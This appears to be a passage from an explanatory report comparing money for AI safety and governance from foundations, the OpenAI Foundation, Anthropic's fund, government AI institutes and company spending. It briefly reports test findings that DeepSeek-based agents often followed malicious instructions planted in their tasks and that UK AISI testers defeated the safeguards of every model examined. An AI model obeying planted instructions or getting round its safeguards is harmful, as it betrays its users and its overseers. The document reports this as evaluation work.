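Ford's clearest commitment on AI is its membership of Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) names MacArthur, Packard, Mellon, Doris Duke, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and a Siegel family foundation among the other members. The members object to how much control AI companies have over the technology. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them".

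Each member has to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Grants in these areas can fund either the use of AI or its governance. Under "education", for example, a foundation could pay for software that tutors children or for a campaign to keep untested tutoring software out of schools.

Members make their own grants, which they began to coordinate in autumn 2025. They also planned to start pooling some money in 2026, in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that runs funds for other donors. A member making its own grants stays close to its usual causes. Mellon, which supports the humanities, can satisfy the rule by helping artists, without ever funding a group that tests AI models. A pooled fund can more easily support work outside every member's programmes, and a small organisation can apply to it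 without having to persuade the staff of all ten members. The coalition's effect on AI governance therefore depends partly on how much money its members pool.

The pledge averages $100 million a year for the coalition, or $10 million for each member. Ford, MacArthur and Packard probably contribute more than the average because they are much larger than members such as Mozilla.

Some of this money is probably not new. A member could meet the coalition's rule with grants it would have made anyway, and MacArthur already funded work on AI through its technology programme. If half of the $500 million would have gone to the same groups without the coalition, Humanity AI adds $50 million a year, along with any benefits of coordination among its members.

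In November 2023, two years before Humanity AI, US vice president Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would give more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla and Omidyar Network joined both efforts. There seems to be no joint account of what the ten foundations paid, so it is hard to tell whether they had spent the $200 million by October 2025 or whether part of it also counts towards Humanity AI's $500 million. If they meant to spend it over three years, they were already giving about $67 million a year, and Humanity AI raised the annual rate by half, much less than the rise from $200 million to $500 million suggests.

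### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it finished a restructuring in which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received shares in it. Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the shares were worth about $130 billion and that the foundation would get more if the company's value rose to a certain level.

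The foundation's first tax filing since then valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a *New York Times* report, divides the total into $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. This is more than any other American charity has, including Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

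Almost none of the $167 billion was cash. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, the $167 billion is an estimate of what buyers might pay. The foundation has to sell shares or raise cash another way before it can pay a laboratory or a think tank.

The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the 5% annual payout rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to spend about $8.2 billion a year, based on assets of $167 billion. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets, though it had held its shares for only two months.

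Giving has grown quickly since then, but the published figures describe money at very different stages.

| Amount | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $25bn | Pledge without a timetable | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| At least $1bn | Plan for the year from March 2026 | All programmes |
| $1bn | Grant commitments approved in the eight months to December 2026 | All programmes |
| Several hundred million dollars | Paid out by December 2026 | All programmes |

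The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge gets the most attention, but the foundation had not said how fast it would spend the money when it made its first grants after the restructuring, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* sets out its plan to spend $1 billion. December totals in the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) suggest that the foundation has kept to that plan, at least in approvals. Even if all of the approved $1 billion counted towards the $25 billion pledge, 96% of the pledge would still be unallocated.

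Much of the money is for medicine and for ordinary charities that want to try AI. In April the OpenAI Foundation announced $100 million for its first life science grants, which concentrate on Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific data sets. Another $50 million went in October to 163 American non-profits, whose projects appear in the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). A legal aid group in California is trying out AI for client intake, and a jazz workshop in Nashville wants to make its concert archive searchable.

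The AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, comes closest to governance. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. He now thinks society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and coordination between companies. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Under model safety, Zaremba wants to support public systems for checking that companies deploy models safely, and independent institutions that evaluate models. Taylor's update adds stronger industry standards. This is governance work, though the model safety part also covers basic technical research.

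Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would name the recipients "soon". That is over twice what Longview, the second-largest specialised funder, gave in 2025. At the start of October 2026, the foundation's home page still linked to the same post for the latest on the programme. Without a list of grants, outsiders cannot tell whether most of the money is going to testing AI models, detecting new viruses or studying child development. The foundation has been more open about its community grants, naming all 163 recipients on the day it announced them.

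### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it listed on the stock market. The company committed 5% of its shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the number as 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November.

The fund can grow faster than the company. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company says that its board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch has reported that the baseline is $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The next addition could then come at $124.50. If the board agreed to it and the total number of shares stayed the same, the fund would go from

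5% of the company at $83 a share = $70 billion

to

7% of the company at $124.50 a share = $148 billion

A 50% rise in the share price would therefore more than double the fund. But the board can decline to add the shares, and Anthropic has not yet published details of the later milestones.

The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. Like the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the fund has no required payout and does not have to publish its grants. However, Anthropic has promised not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

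EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that Anthropic was still seeking the stockholder approval the plan required. The company's stock market filing lists the shares as contributed, so stockholders have presumably given it. Anthropic has not announced who will oversee the fund, who will receive money or when payments will begin. It has mentioned large donations to established non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has not mentioned AI governance, and it intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company.

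The fund's value also changes a lot from day to day. Every $1 change in the share price changes it by $847 million. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later, on 23 November, so the fund lost about $8 billion on paper. That is roughly fourteen times what all the specialised funders gave in 2025.

The fund could hardly sell all its shares at once for $74 billion, because a sale that large would probably push the price down further. It holds almost as many shares as the 980 million Anthropic sold in its stock market debut, which raised a record $81.3 billion. Smaller sales are much easier. At $87.64 a share, the fund could raise $1 billion by selling about 1.3% of its shares.

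### Pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic's staff and founders have promised more than the company. About half of the employees pledge shares to charity through a matching programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated, at a share price of about $95, that employees had pledged $23 billion and that Anthropic would add $53 billion. At $87.64 a share, the total would be about $70 billion.

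Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the pledges in October using the share price from the last private funding round. A few weeks later, the pledges were worth $112 billion at the public offering price, although the founders had not pledged any more shares.

Some of these pledges are firmer than others. In its stock market filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. The founders must also wait up to a year after the listing to sell most of their shares. The employees' gifts are further along, but most shareholders may not sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and many employees will be unable to sell or donate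 most of their shares before spring 2027. Much of what they donate may then go into donor-advised funds, which also have no payout requirement, so a working charity could wait years for the money.

Anthropic says the fund and all these pledges total roughly 20% of its shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). At the prices above, that is about three billion shares, three times as many as the company sold in its debut. Donors could not sell them quickly without lowering the share price.

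Anthropic already gives some money directly. It has promised $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. By late November, $500,000 of the San Francisco money had gone to named charities. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This gift clearly pays for governance, but it is corporate political spending and not part of any charitable fund.

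### How much of this is for governance?

None of these funders publishes a figure for AI governance, so the estimates below depend on assumptions. For Gates, the upper figure assumes that 5% of the $1 billion pays for testing, standards or advice to governments, which is probably too high. For Humanity AI, the range assumes that 40–80% of the grants go to policy, advocacy and related research, and that Ford gives $10–30 million of the coalition's $100 million a year. MacArthur and Packard each have roughly half of Ford's endowment, so the estimate puts each at $10–20 million a year, out of about $350 million in grants. For the OpenAI Foundation, the estimate assumes that a sixth to a half of the $130 million for resilience supports governance.

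| Funder | AI money | Governance | Governance as a share of all giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | $500m a year | $0–25m a year | Well under 1% |
| Ford | $10–30m a year | $4–24m a year | 0.5–3.5% |
| MacArthur and Packard, each | $10–20m a year | $4–16m a year | 1–5% |
| All ten members of Humanity AI | $100m a year | $40–80m a year | Not estimated |
| OpenAI Foundation | Up to $1bn approved in eight months | $20–65m | 2–7% |
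| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No grants announced | None announced | No giving yet |

The Humanity AI row already includes the money in the Ford, MacArthur and Packard rows, so adding them to it would count that money twice. The Gates and Humanity AI rows are pledges, while the OpenAI Foundation row includes both approved grants and grants the foundation was still finalising.

The estimate for Ford is the most likely to go out of date, because the foundation could make AI a large part of any of its seven new programmes. The estimate for Gates is less likely to change. Even if the foundation moved a tenth of its AI pledge into governance, that would be $50 million a year, around 1% or less of its budget of several billion dollars.

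A small decision by one of the newer funds could affect AI governance funding more than a large one by an older foundation. If the Anthropic fund sold 1% of its shares a year at the November price and gave a tenth of the proceeds to AI governance, it would provide about $74 million a year, close to the upper estimate for all ten members of Humanity AI.

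## What do government AI centres have to spend, and how independent are they?

Government AI centres are small. CAISI, the US centre, may spend up to $10 million a year, and UK AISI has about eight times as much. The US government spends far more on research that advances or applies AI than on research into its safety or governance. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a company to hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office can, but it belongs to the European Commission, which also promotes the AI industry. Ministers and officials can rename, redirect or shrink most of these centres without a legislature's approval.

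### CAISSI's changing name and task

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The institute had no inspection powers, so it relied on agreements with the leading AI companies. In late 2024, it worked with UK AISI under these agreements to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

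The institute survived the change of president, but MeriTalk notes that its mission and name changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials told it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. That September it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

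It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

### CAISSI's budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. The statement accompanying the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of AI work through the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million.

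If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing or outside contracts. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, gets about as much from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, whose three-year grant averages $9.6 million a year.

Several larger figures for CAISSI are in circulation, and Congress has not provided any of them.

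| Amount | Stage |
|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Appropriated for fiscal 2026 |
| Up to $15m | House committee's recommendation for fiscal 2027 |
| $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Authorisation in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
| $100m a year | Amendment to that bill, which its sponsor withdrew |

The $20 million comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give the centre a legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million instead because the centre would have too many duties for the smaller sum. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre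 could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure too but wanted to settle it later so that the bill could keep moving. The White House doesn't seem opposed in principle. FedScoop reports that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources.

An authorisation only sets a maximum, and the members of Congress who write the spending bills have offered less. In its report on the fiscal 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for the centre. That money would also have to cover a new grant programme to make AI chips more secure and verify their location. If the grants took $5 million, the centre would have no more for testing than in 2026. The committee also wants a new framework for securing AI systems, drawing on the centre's work, and public guidance on open-source models,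 both within 180 days.

The same report would cut NIST's research account by a fifth, from $1.25 billion to $1 billion. It sets aside $25 million for forensic science and up to $8 million to train emergency workers to fly drones. The centre's $15 million is respectable by NIST's standards but very little for testing the world's most advanced AI models.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. The House spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), left committee on 15 May, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft on 12 November. Agencies were running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Under such a law, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programmes. CAISSI would therefore stay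 at about $10 million a year, and the chip grants would have to wait.

CAISSI is easy to overlook because its budget is small. The Senate bill provides a total of $81 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so CAISSI's $10 million is about one dollar in every 8,000. Adding $90 million would barely change the total, but few members of Congress will hold up the bill over CAISSI.

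### Who controls CAISSI?

CAISI has had no permanent leader since July. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. One official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still acting director in November.

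CAISSI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The missing reports matter more than the turnover in its leadership, because outsiders can use a government test only if they can read the results. The Associated Press compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. CAISSI cannot set binding standards, and without public reports it also cannot help customers or journalists compare products.

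In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

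The story is evidence of a risk to the centre's independence, but it does not describe any case in which the White House changed a finding. The missing reports are firmer evidence that something has gone wrong, although the cause is unclear. Officials may have ordered the halt, or a small staff without a permanent director may have had other priorities.

Companies also have influence over the centre because they share their models voluntarily, and one that disliked its results could share less next time. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want better testing, but a developer also has reason to prefer a federal tester that cannot block releases over a regulator that can. In September, Trump asked the companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November, his administration had not said how it would check compliance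 (ABC News). CAISSI would be an obvious choice to do this if it had enough staff.

### UK AISI

UK AISI is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government funded with £100 million in 2023. In 2025 its website listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That budget fits the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI, the US centre, has about an eighth of UK AISI's funding. UK AISI can also use national supercomputers, so its budget understates its resources.

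Like CAISSI, the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Companies have still let the institute test many models before release, probably because the tests are useful to them. Its staff look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the developer, who can fix the weaknesses before the public finds them.

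UK AISI has published much more than CAISSI. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which companies and other governments also use. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 advanced models. In early 2024, models could complete about a tenth of the cybersecurity tasks that the institute rates as apprentice level, and by late 2025 they could complete about half. Testers also found a way to defeat the safeguards of every system they examined, though this took many more hours on some newer models. The report mostly described trends without ranking named companies' products. This presumably helps the institute keep its access to models, but it makes the results less useful to someone choosing between them.

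The institute survived the change of government in 2024 with its core work intact. But in February 2025 a Labour minister, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He did not need a vote in Parliament to do this. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A government that hopes to use a company's products and attract its investment may not welcome damaging test results for the company's latest model, even if ministers never interfere with the testers.

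### The EU AI Office and smaller centres

The EU AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack, so a company cannot end its scrutiny by refusing to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

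The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, policy officials, and people working on research and the use of AI in industry. To get more technical expertise, it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Contractors can supply some of the expertise the office lacks, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

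The office's powers are protected by law, and removing them would take the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so it is better protected than CAISI from a single election or minister. But it is not an independent agency, because its staff work for the Commission, which also runs programmes to help European AI companies grow and negotiates with the US over trade.

Canada's centre is closer in size to the US centre, CAISI. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Some of the money goes to outside researchers through CIFAR, a research charity. Singapore gave the job to a centre it had set up at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. University researchers may be freer to publish than civil servants, but they still depend on the government for funding.

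| Centre | Money or staff | Can it compel companies? | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Up to $10m a year | No | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| UK AISI | £66m a year in 2025 | No | Science ministry |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Yes | European Commission |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | No | Industry ministry |
| Singapore | S$50m to start the host centre | No | University |

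### Public money for AI research

The US government also pays for AI research through much larger budgets, but most of that research aims to make AI more capable or to use it in other fields.

In July 2026 Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science, to be spent on research awards, data sets and facilities. Most of it is probably not new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that it will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The plan is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House effort launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. A year after the launch, its director was still asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). NIST's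 contribution is typical. In August the agency announced two projects, to be run through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Such projects may be worthwhile, but they don't help a regulator judge whether a new model is dangerous.

The NSF, which funds much of the research in American universities, has said it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. Much of this supports basic computer science, and only a little is explicitly for safety, including a $20 million programme on safe learning systems that Open Philanthropy helped to fund.

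NSF's future budget is very uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $3.96 billion, 55% less than the $8.75 billion enacted for 2026. The House bill provides $7 billion and the Senate draft $8.83 billion. The administration wants to protect AI funding while cutting almost everything else. It also wants to close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which supports the economists and political scientists who might study how AI affects workers or how well AI rules work. NSF's AI budget could therefore grow while its support for AI governance research shrinks. The Senate draft rejects the closure. The House bill doesn't mention it, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science groups.

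The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford. It could help with both capability and safety, since a university team could use its share to look for hidden flaws in a published model or to build a better one. NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024, and in September 2026 NSF set up an operations centre for it under UC San Diego and UT Austin (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The advocacy group ARI welcomed $30 million for NAIRR in a funding bill, apparently the one for fiscal 2026. If an hour on an advanced AI chip costs $2, that would buy 15 million hours, or about 1,700 chips running all year. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make NAIRR permanent.

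Defence budgets are larger still. The Defense Department requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, for uses such as autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis. Its research agency, DARPA, has also paid for some safety work, including a programme to stop adversaries from fooling image-recognition systems. Civilian regulators can use the published part of this work, but the military keeps many of its test results secret.

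| US public money | Amount | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for science | $5bn | Announced, from agencies' budgets | Applying AI |
| Defence AI | $1.8bn | Requested for fiscal 2025 | Applying and advancing AI |
| NSF's AI research | Over $700m a year | NSF's own estimate | Mostly advancing AI |
| NIST's AI work, including CAISSI | At least $55m | Appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Measurement and standards |
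| NAIRR | $30m | Appropriated, apparently for fiscal 2026 | Computing for any AI research |

There is no official total for US government spending on AI safety and governance, so any figure depends on assumptions. If we count all of CAISI's $10 million, a quarter to all of the other $45 million that NIST must spend on AI, and 2–5% of NSF's $700 million, the total is roughly $35–90 million a year, leaving out defence. Specialised funders gave about $570 million to AI safety and governance in 2025, at least six times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because some of their grants pay for work outside the US.

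### What can the centres do at this size?

Suppose CAISSI has 40 staff and 24 of them test models, in four teams covering cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. If testing each model occupies all four teams for six weeks, they can test eight or nine models a year. The other 16 people write guidance, answer Congress, advise other agencies and run the office. Several leading companies each release more than one important model a year, so the centre would have to skip some or test them less thoroughly. UK AISI tested 30 or more models in about two years, which suggests that these assumptions are roughly right, since it had several times the staff but also did a lot of research.

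At $20 million a year, CAISSI could probably test most major American releases for a few dangers. It would struggle to follow a model after release, when developers change it and customers connect it to new tools. Obernolte's $100 million would give CAISSI a slightly larger budget than UK AISI's. It would pay for about 300 people and leave $25 million for computing, though the centre would have to compete with AI companies for staff and could not hire that many quickly.

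Some of the centre's work could move elsewhere in NIST. In July the agency launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using unreleased data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Withholding the data makes the grades more trustworthy, because developers cannot train their models on the questions. But a platform for grading performance cannot replace specialists who can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

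Congress is also adding to NIST's work faster than to its funding. At the June meeting where it approved the CAISSI bill, the House Science Committee also backed bills that would have NIST track flaws in AI systems, develop ways to document models and support research on where digital content comes from. In April, a group of House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026), but a month later the appropriators proposed cutting the agency's total budget by 30%. Although more than half of that cut would fall on buildings, it would still leave NIST with fewer researchers for the new tasks.

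### Changes of government

CAISI is the most exposed of the larger centres because it exists by executive decision, so a president could close it without repealing a law. Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law, which could give it some protection even if its budget stayed small. But if the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte is also working with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would make CAISI permanent and override many state AI laws. Legislators who want a stronger federal centre may vote against that package to protect their own states' rules.

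Even if a centre's budget is secure, the executive can delay money that Congress has provided. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up, and he said he did not know the details. The White House budget office has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal grants. Kratsios defended the proposal as a way to fund bolder ideas, while thousands of scientists objected. If the proposal takes effect, university research on AI safety will be as exposed to politics as CAISI is.

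Congress may oppose the Trump administration's science cuts more strongly in 2027. Alder (2026), in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, reports that Democrat Zoe Lofgren expects to lead the House Science Committee and has "a lot to cover" on the cuts. The committee could question officials about the missing CAISI reports, but it doesn't write the spending bills, and any new law would still need Senate approval and normally the president's signature.

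## How do these sums compare with what companies spend?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of at least $720 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres. At that rate, they would spend in about seven hours what the specialised funders gave to AI safety and governance in all of 2025. The gap is much smaller for AI policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each report spending only a few million dollars a year on federal lobbying, far less than foundations spend on governance. However, election committees backed by the industry have raised much more than their opponents.

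### Cloud companies' stakes in AI laboratories

AI laboratories need enormous computing power to train and run their models, and they rent most of it from cloud companies' data centres. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also among the laboratories' largest investors.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares Google bought when Anthropic went public in November. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's 14.6% was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion, so together they had made roughly $260 billion on paper.

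Microsoft, OpenAI's first big corporate backer, invested $1 billion in 2019 and later raised its commitment to $13 billion. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion. Other investors have since put in far more cash. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. All three had paid in full by October, according to *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, which puts SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI at about $64.6 billion. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported another $11 billion.

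### How the deals work

Amazon paid its $18 billion to Anthropic in stages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) lists $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, then two $5 billion purchases of non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026. Another $15 billion was still available to Anthropic under the same agreement. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price, each dollar lent at the lower conversion price was worth nearly $40 in shares. Amazon has converted only some of its notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6%.

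Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing power from Amazon by April 2036 and $121.3 billion from Google by July 2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) also reports a $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft. Anthropic pays as the companies deliver the capacity, and it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

Anthropic has therefore promised to buy about six times as much from Amazon as Amazon has invested in it, and nearly four times as much from Google as Google has invested. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, less than half of what it owes the three cloud companies, so it has to find most of the rest from customers and new investors. The cloud companies' online marketplaces, which keep a fee on each sale,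 brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors often make later stages of their funding conditional. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion at first and promised $35 billion more if OpenAI listed on the stock market or made a major technical breakthrough. Amazon paid the rest in the summer, although neither had happened. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%* (张) reports that Amazon agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which allowed Amazon to sell cloud services to OpenAI. Gaining OpenAI as a large customer seems to have mattered more to Amazon than the original conditions.

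The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic, instead of cash, as payment for leased chips. In normal conditions, the notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt.

These deals also create work for regulators. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic must by law balance its stockholders' interests against a public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a company that supplies a laboratory's computers and sells its products can influence it without a vote. Anthropic warns investors that its partners' conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Competition authorities may want independent research on such deals, which the companies involved have little reason to fund.

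### Capital spending

The cloud companies put far more into their own data centres than into other companies' laboratories. In October, Amazon forecast capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*). They had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. The year's total will be nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. For five companies, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

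Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But even half of the four companies' spending would be more than 600 times what the specialised funders gave in 2025.

Larger figures in the news usually cover many years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts what five companies have promised to spend on data centres, leases and energy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covers Anthropic alone, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. None of these totals should be compared with one year's grants. Adding them to the cloud companies' capital spending would also count some money twice, because Anthropic's payments to Google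 help pay for data centres already included in Google's figures.

### Safety research inside the laboratories

None of the leading laboratories seems to publish what it spends on safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later.

According to its filing, Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees, which comes to about $830,000 per employee a year before salaries. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year and 5–10% of the staff work on safety, Anthropic would spend $265–530 million a year on these researchers, not counting their computing. The percentages are guesses, but on this rough estimate, one laboratory's safety payroll could be about as large as all the specialised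 funders' grants in 2025.

A non-profit can hire several researchers for $1 million, so Anthropic's money buys less work than the comparison implies. Anthropic also chooses which questions its researchers study and which results they publish. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves the product, so the company would probably pay for it anyway, but it has less reason to pay for a study of whether governments should license its models.

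### Lobbying and elections

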